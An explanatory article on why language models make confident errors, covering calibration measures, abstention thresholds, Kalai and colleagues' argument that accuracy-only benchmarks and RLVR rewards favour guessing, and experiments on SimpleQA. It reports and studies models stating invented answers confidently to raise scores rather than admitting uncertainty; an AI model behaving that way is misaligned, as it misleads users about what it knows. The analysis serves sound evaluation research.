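# Confident error under performance pressure, and whether AI systems can be built to hesitate

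## What confidence, hesitation and confident error mean

A confident error is a wrong answer or action that an AI system produces without showing appropriate doubt. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually call a confident factual error a hallucination. Researchers in AI safety and machine learning evaluation have not settled whether training and testing make systems more prone to confident errors, or whether engineers can build systems that hesitate at the right moments.

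For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; the article gives the correct answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT noted that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it expressed no doubt that its own expansion exists. None of the three said it didn't know or asked where the abbreviation had come up.

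That May, the same group had asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The inconsistency is a fair sign that the model did not know, but a person who asked once would have seen only a date.

Abstention, which was missing in both cases, means declining to answer or act because of uncertainty. Saying "I don't know" is its plainest form, and asking for missing context is another. Declining to explain how to build a weapon is not abstention, because the chatbot refuses on policy grounds regardless of how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also separate two sources of uncertainty. One is uncertainty in the question itself, as when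 an abbreviation has several meanings, and the other is missing knowledge, such as an unlisted birthday. They recommend abstention for the first and looking things up, or further training, for the second. But a chatbot that doesn't know a birthday and has no web search can't look it up, so it should abstain too.

### How a language model is made, and where pressure enters

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), outlines the stages in which developers build a language model. The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, which is about 0.7 if that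 probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Applying this predictor repeatedly, adding each new word to the text, gives the base model, which can write fluent prose but is not yet a good assistant.

Post-training turns it into one. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the answers it scores highly more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the human judgement with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program against tests. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version. The model produces a group of answers to one question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each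 answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

Optimisation pressure is anything that pushes a system towards a higher score. The rewards in post-training are its most direct source because they change the model itself. They also favour whatever the raters like, because a reward model inherits the biases of the people whose choices it learned from, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

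Pressure enters a second time when developers choose between models. A team may train several versions and release the one that does best on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Choosing by score does not change a model's internal settings, but the choices add up, and Kalai and colleagues note that scores guide the selection of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. Finally, pressure can come from instructions given to the model in use. An operator or user can write "make your best guess even if you are unsure", or the opposite. Such an instruction affects behaviour only for the length of a conversation and can be removed by deleting a sentence, whereas undoing the effect of a training reward takes more training.

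### Which number counts as confidence

Comparing a system's confidence with its accuracy requires a measure of confidence, and there are several candidates. The oldest for language models is the probability of the answer's words, which the model computes anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual words gives the probability of the whole answer. Ten words at 95% each come to about 60%, so long answers score lower just because they are long. Researchers often correct for length, in this case by taking the tenth root, which brings back the 95%. Even then, the figure describes one wording of the answer rather than the claim itself. If a model is equally likely to phrase the same right answer in two ways, neither phrasing can have a probability above 50%.

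One can also ask the model to state a figure, such as "I am 80% sure", or sample several answers and count how often they agree. Sampling would have exposed the birthday guesses, but it takes more computation. Hedging and declining to answer are signals too, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that chatbot users see only the text, never the internal probabilities. These measures need not agree, so *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats reported and internal confidence as separate quantities. It examines whether they rise and fall together, whether they are similar in size, and whether each matches the model's accuracy.

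### Four quantities that pressure could change

"The model has become overconfident" can mean at least four things. The model may answer more often, its confidence may no longer match its accuracy, its confidence may no longer be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or it may only sound more certain.

**Coverage** is the share of cases in which the system answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, call the error rate among the answered cases selective risk. It is a mistake to look at either figure alone, because a system can achieve very low selective risk by answering only a few easy questions.

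**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. Because calibration is a property of many forecasts together, no single wrong answer can show that a system is badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident errors, since five of every 100 answers it gives at 95% confidence should be wrong.

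The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and 0 for the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

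The ECE depends on how researchers group the answers. If 80 of the second hundred answers had been right, confidence would have been 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second, giving an ECE of 0.20. But with all 200 answers in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be 0. A reported ECE is therefore somewhat suspect if the researchers don't say how they formed the groups.

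**Discrimination** is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. The original example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 1,800, and the other 4,500 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.55, barely better than chance.

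Calibration can easily improve or worsen without any change in discrimination. If every 90% in the example is relabelled as 70%, calibration becomes perfect, but discrimination stays the same because the ranking of the answers hasn't changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that inflating every confidence by the same amount also leaves the AUROC unchanged. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both warn that a system can easily look calibrated by attaching its average accuracy to every answer. In the example, every answer would get 65%, so the ECE would be zero, but the confidence would be useless for finding the errors.

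| Confidence on the two groups of 100 | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |

The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is lower for the second row than for the third, even though their ECEs are equal.

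The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best score on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right and states the probability q should expect a Brier score of (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0.7. This depends on squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Without the squaring, stating 70% would give an average score of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so exaggerating confidence would improve the score.

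**Tone** is how sure the answer sounds. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) rates it from 0, for hesitant or non-committal wording, to 1, for wording that leaves no room for doubt. Its instructions also give a 1 to a reply that dodges the question, which separates declining to answer from answering timidly. Translating tone into a probability is harder. For the sentence "I believe the answer is apple", *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) accepts both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings.

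Coverage can change while calibration stays the same. If the system in the second row of the table, with its accurate confidence levels of 70% and 60%, answers only when its confidence is above 65%, it answers 100 of the 200 questions and gets 30 wrong. If the threshold is lowered to 50%, it answers all 200 and gets 70 wrong. It hesitates less and makes more than twice as many errors, but it is just as well calibrated. Whether the 40 additional errors are confident ones depends on tone. A wrong date is a confident error if the system states it without adding that it is "about 60% sure".

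### When answering beats abstaining

How high the bar should be is an old problem in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a machine that may reject a case instead of classifying it. In the form now common for language models, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the error penalty (some papers write L). If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

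p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering is better when p − λ + λp is above 0, that is, when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. At λ = 1 it is 50%, at λ = 3 it is 75%, and at λ = 9 it is 90%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points at λ = 3, so the system should keep it back. At λ = 0, where most benchmarks set it, the threshold is zero and one should always answer, however slim the chance. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. That is a slip, as its own formula gives 3.)

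Franc and colleagues state the same rule in terms of losses. If an error carries a loss of 1 and rejecting a case carries a smaller loss, the system should reject whenever the chance of error exceeds that smaller loss. A penalty of λ = 3 corresponds to a rejection loss of 1 ÷ (1 + λ), or 0.25. Replacing the penalty with partial credit for abstaining, in this case 75% of a point, doesn't change when the system should answer.

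This leaves open what λ should be. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an abbreviation with an invented figure for how much weight a lift can carry, and no single penalty suits both. Where nobody can choose a penalty, a designer can instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system ranks cases by their risk of error and answers the safest ones up to some cut-off. Good discrimination is therefore enough when coverage is fixed, because the system only has to rank the cases well.

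When wrong answers carry a stated penalty, the level of confidence also has to be right. The system described earlier assigns 90% confidence to its answers on the first hundred questions but gets 70 right. At λ = 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, so it answers those hundred and scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. It correctly abstains on the second hundred. A system with the same knowledge but 70% confidence on the first hundred would abstain throughout and score 0. At λ = 0, both systems would answer everything and score 130, so the first system's overconfidence would not lower its score.

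## How scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most well-known benchmarks don't penalise errors, so a wrong guess scores the same as an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues give this as half of their explanation for confident falsehoods, first in a preprint of September 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026. For the other half, they argue that learning to predict text in pretraining makes a model produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Later training could remove many of them, but developers judge models largely by accuracy, and guessing tends to raise accuracy.

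### Why predicting text produces false statements

A model that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free text would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that answered "I don't know" to everything. To show that realistic models do err, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the simpler task of labeling them valid or invalid. In the labeling task, half of the statements are true and drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

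Any language model can do this job. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and labels the statement valid if that probability is above 1 ÷ F, where F is the number of plausible falsehoods. With V for the number of valid statements, the theorem reads:

share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V ÷ F − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

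The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. A falsehood above the cut-off makes up 1 ÷ 2F of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1 ÷ F, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorter's. The sorter also makes errors when it rejects true statements to which the model gives too little probability. If δ is small, the model gives roughly the right total probability to the statements below the cut-off, so any probability missing from the true ones must go to false ones below the cut-off.

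Suppose the training text never mentions a particular person's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all. Its error rate is 50%, because half the statements it is tested on are true and it rejects those too. No statement lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0 and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

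The bound is only informative if falsehoods far outnumber truths, as they do for birthdays. With one falsehood for every truth, V ÷ F is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing (a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions). The proof also assumes error-free training text, which is generous because real text contains mistakes that a model can copy.

The remaining condition is that δ is small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, multiplying all those probabilities by one factor and rescaling the rest would lower the training penalty. Pretraining should make this adjustment if the model is flexible enough. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

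### The floor set by facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, the sorting error depends on how much the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the unseen share from the sample. If a fifth of the animals in a naturalist's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is also about a fifth.

Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to a simplified world in which each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get birthdays wrong at least about 20% of the time. In a supplement, they prove this by treating any answer missing from the training text as if it were picked after training ended. They can do this because the text holds no information about that answer, so no model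 can tell the right date from the wrong ones better than chance.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose that out of every 100 birthday statements, 20 are about people who appear once and 80 are about ten celebrities who appear eight times each. Only 20% of the statements are one-offs, but two-thirds of the people appear just once. The error rate likewise applies to questions that follow the same pattern as the text, with most of them about celebrities. Someone who asked only about obscure people would see far more errors.

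The figure of about 20% also leaves out a correction, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. The full bound subtracts 2 ÷ F, (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, and δ. With 364 wrong dates and δ at 0, the guaranteed floor is roughly 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. This floor is close to the highest one can prove, because the same theorem describes a calibrated model with an error rate of only about 20%. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

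Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the floor, since the theorem already allows for such replies. A model that imitates text learns how often people admit ignorance about a question. That frequency depends on what the writers knew, so it is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

One-off facts don't account for every error. Country capitals appear so often that the predicted minimum error rate for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles tend to appear repeatedly too, in reference lists and on personal web pages, and models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their preprint gives a clearer example of a model unsuited to its task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model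 receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

All of this applies to base models, before post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would have a large δ, because it would abstain far more often than the people whose writing it was meant to imitate. "Calibration" in the theorem therefore means fidelity to the training text. A chatbot can stop imitating that text and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

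### Why a guess never loses points

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on birthdays missing from its training data, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this would lower its benchmark score. When errors carry no penalty, a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Their proof holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model has to guess to maximize its expected score.

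Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. A model that can search has to guess less often, but some questions have no findable answer, and on those guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance. Accuracy scoring also discourages vague answers, even though they may be true and useful. A grader that expects a date will give no credit for "sometime in autumn" but might give the point to "30 September".

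Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher, although it made about 3.7 times as many errors.

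When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, their accuracy ranking reversed. GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2% right. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right. Most of the answers it had previously withheld would evidently have been wrong, but abstaining had still lowered its accuracy score.

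To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise found no reward for abstaining in any of the four benchmarks it examined.

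Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests do reward abstention. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "I don't know" is the correct answer to some questions, such as when a model is asked which of two people of different religions seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. But Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the surveyed benchmarks when presenting their models, so the sample covers scores that developers care about.

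Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. This measure can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that gets every question wrong can still have zero calibration error if it states 0% confidence each time.

### An experiment with stated and unstated penalties

If scoring by accuracy discourages caution, a technique that reduces errors should look bad on an accuracy benchmark and good on one that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

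In one condition, the models saw only the question. In the other, they also saw its scoring rule, which set the error penalty at 0, 1, 3 or 9. The rule was worded as credit for abstaining rather than a deduction for errors, so a penalty of 3 became 75% credit for an abstention. A small comparison suggested that the wording made little difference. The table gives each model's average score without the check and then with it.

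| Model | Rule unstated, λ = 0 (accuracy) | Rule unstated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

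When the rule is unstated, the check cuts GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. At a penalty of 1, the score is accuracy minus the error rate, so an accuracy of 0.49 and a score of 0.05 imply errors on about 44% of the questions. With the check, the error rate falls to about 14%. For every 100 questions, the check therefore removes about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Most users would presumably prefer that result, but GPT-5 would score 7 points lower on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy.

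A small penalty would be enough to change this. Giving up 7 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones raises the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 7/30, or about a quarter of a point. The threshold is roughly 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. So a benchmark doesn't need exactly the right penalty to stop discouraging this remedy, since half a point or slightly more would work for all four models.

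Stating the scoring rule raises scores even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because the models abstain more when told that errors lose points. Claude Opus 4.5 gains most when the instructions tell it to guess, which raises its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

With the rule stated, the check improves every score in the table, including accuracy. The accuracy gain is partly a result of the experiment's design. Abstaining is pointless at a stated penalty of 0 (λ = 0), so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains at λ = 0 are only 0.01 or 0.02, and they come from having two attempts rather than from caution. The experiment does show that a developer can use a stated rule to decide when to apply the cautious procedure, and so can include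 it without sacrificing accuracy.

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. A score below zero at λ = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A well-calibrated model that couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would have abstained throughout and scored 0, so poor discrimination alone can't explain this result. Either the models were overconfident or they didn't follow the rule, and the scores don't show which. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still answered too often.

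Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised. They used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four models. The experiment also covers only short factual questions. Checking whether two attempts agree is much harder for a long report or a piece of software than for a date.

### Do leaderboards make models guess?

The theorem about guessing describes what a model should do if its only aim is a high score. It doesn't show whether developers have steered real models towards that aim. Kalai and colleagues don't trace the development of any model, so they can't show that a team released a version prone to guessing because it ranked higher on a leaderboard.

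Their own data suggest that developers have considerable freedom to resist this incentive. Abstention rates calculated from the table, for models shown only the question, are about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 4% for Grok 4, 7% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. All four developers faced much the same benchmarks. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, yet their rates are 63% and 3%. A shared incentive can't explain differences this large, so they must come largely from choices in training. The incentive may still pull all models towards guessing, and GPT-5-mini's higher abstention rate did come with a lower accuracy score.

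*The Missing "I Don't Know"* narrows the claim further, arguing that a benchmark used to choose between finished models changes what a model learns only if developers also train on it. Reforming the scores would therefore not replace training a model for honesty, but it would stop penalising developers who try. Training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they guess would give more direct evidence of whether the rules cause guessing.

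Three of the four researchers, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, also have a conflict of interest, because they work or have worked at OpenAI and their argument shifts some of the blame for hallucinations from the companies that build chatbots to the people who write benchmarks. OpenAI chooses which scores to advertise and could lead with error rates. The conflict is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much of the problem to attribute to leaderboards, but not a reason to doubt the theorems, whose proofs anyone can check, or the experiment, whose code is public.

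### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful cases is more than fifty years old, and researchers have often penalised errors when testing for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose changing where the penalty appears, by having existing benchmarks state it in the question, a format they call an open rubric. Similarly, India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance examinations deduct points for wrong answers or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates could read the rule in the instructions.

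In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a practical reason for stating the penalty in the question. Nobody can agree on a single correct penalty, and if the penalty is unstated, a model tuned for λ = 1 will lose to a more cautious model on a test that uses λ = 9. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every value by adjusting how often it answers, so even an arbitrary penalty is fair to all models. They also want mainstream tests such as SWE-bench to adopt this change, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test as long as every other score rewards guessing.

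The main weakness of the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt includes a scoring rule but keep guessing otherwise, and so get excellent open-rubric scores without helping ordinary users.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the opposite approach for this reason. It tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for an error, which puts the answering threshold at 80%. The systems receive only the question, so the scores measure how readily they abstain by default. This is closer to what a customer experiences, but it penalises systems for missing a threshold that the prompt doesn't state. A system whose designers had aimed for a 60% threshold would lose points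 even if it met that target exactly. The two kinds of test measure different things, and a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to deploy needs both.

High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, that found errors in 6.49% of the questions and in 57% of those on virology (a small group, so the second figure is uncertain). If every faulty question made the grader reject a right answer, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 0.94 under ordinary grading but only 0.35 at a penalty of 9. Benchmark designers who want to reward 90% confidence need answer keys that are well over 90% reliable.

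### Benchmarks that charge for errors

Some evaluations now penalise wrong answers. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues mention, subtracts a point for each error. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that also penalises errors, explicitly to stop rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis, the company that publishes the test's index, scores models from −100 to 100 and does not penalise them for declining to answer. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. This corresponds to a λ of 1 and an answering threshold of 50%, which is probably too low for medical advice but well above the zero threshold of most benchmarks.

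Kalai and colleagues had warned that separate hallucination tests would have little influence as long as the headline figures did not count errors. Artificial Analysis has partly met this objection by also counting AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a single figure for comparing models. In June 2026, the index gave a weight of 8% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4% to avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists higher weights of 10% and 5% for version 5.0.1 of the index.

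Little in the remaining 85% of the index rewards abstention. Several components count the tasks that a model completes. AutomationBench-AA, which carries a weight of 5%, gives zero for an office task if the model breaks a rule, such as one to leave certain records alone. But a model that does nothing also gets zero, because it completes no objectives, so a reckless attempt still can't score worse than doing nothing.

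## How reward-driven training changes confidence

Accuracy scoring, used in benchmarks, is also the training reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is typically 1 for an answer that passes the automatic check and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In experiments, this training fairly consistently makes a model's outputs more alike and leads it to attempt more unanswerable questions. Its effect on calibration is less clear and depends on how researchers measure confidence.

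### What the reward leaves out

The RLVR algorithm described earlier, which compares several answers to the same question, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It calculates a number for each answer, called the advantage, and assigns it to every token in the answer, including the reasoning before the final line. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep these changes small, GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

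In the earlier example, two answers out of eight were right. If one of the other six is "I don't know", it gets the same advantage of −0.58 as the five wrong answers, so training discourages the honest reply as much as the errors. An abstention can never get a positive advantage under this reward, because no answer scores lower. If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.73 when two are right. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. Some of these are lucky guesses, which are rewarded because the checker usually tests only the final answer.

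A reward for correctness alone ignores the model's confidence. Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026) point out in *SCARL* that a right answer the model was unlikely to produce gets the same advantage as one it gives with near certainty, and that a confident error is penalized no more than a tentative one. Pretraining, by contrast, uses a logarithmic penalty that punishes confident errors more heavily.

### Why outputs become more alike

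Researchers measure the spread of a model's outputs by its entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, entropy falls to 0.17.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in RLVR unless developers intervene. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance, Cui and colleagues found. They fitted the relationship with a simple formula,

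R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given set-up. As entropy approaches 0, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. In this picture, a model buys accuracy with entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out.

They propose that entropy falls when the tokens a model already favours have high advantages, and rises when rare tokens do. In their experiments, the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training. This is expected of a reasonably competent model, because its usual way of solving a problem is right more often than its unusual ones.

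Later results suggest that accuracy can rise without the usual fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues devised a method, KL-Cov, that limits updates on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the method, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was also higher, at 40.6% against 38.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 52.2% against 45.8% for one with 32 billion. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of the ordinary run. The formula therefore describes training without such measures, not a fixed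 trade-off between accuracy and entropy.

### A collapse that the objective doesn't require

Ma and colleagues go further and argue that a model must collapse to maximize its reward. Their Proposition 4.1 states that without an explicit reward for entropy, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct path, meaning one complete answer with all its reasoning.

As stated, this is false. The objective is the total probability of all correct paths. If a question has two correct paths, a model that always takes the same one scores 1, and so does a model that takes each half the time. The proof uses a linear programming theorem that guarantees at least one optimum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one path has all the probability. Other optima can exist elsewhere, and even according to the detailed proof in the appendix, any mixture of correct paths has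 the same value.

The cause must then lie in how training moves the model, because a collapsed model scores no better than a varied one. A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. Give each path an adjustable score that determines its probability, and let each update change the score by

probability of the path × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose path A has a probability of 40% and path B 10%, both are right, and a wrong path has the remaining 50%. A right path earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. A's score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because the model takes A four times as often. After one update, A has 49.7%, B has 10.7% and the wrong path has 39.6%. A is now 4.6 times as likely as B, although both earn the same reward. Over many updates, a small initial preference can become a large one.

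Because the collapse comes from the training dynamics and the reward does not require it, developers can avoid it by changing how the updates work, as KL-Cov does, as well as by changing the objective. The collapse is also incomplete. Ke and colleagues found that GRPO raised the share of problems a small model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 54.5% to 66.0%, so the loss of spread had not reduced the number of problems it could solve.

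Even a full collapse wouldn't be overconfidence if it happened only on questions the model gets right. The danger is that the same certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this because a slight change to a question can completely change the right answer but leaves the model's probabilities almost as extreme. Their argument is plausible but not proven, though Jin and colleagues did find that training on mathematics also lowers entropy on other kinds of prompts, by a smaller amount.

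### An older bias from picking the maximum

Researchers knew of a source of excessive optimism in reinforcement learning long before language models. In value-based methods, a system estimates how much reward each action will bring and treats the highest estimate as the value of its situation. This tends to overstate the value, a problem called maximisation bias, which Hado van Hasselt analysed in 2010.

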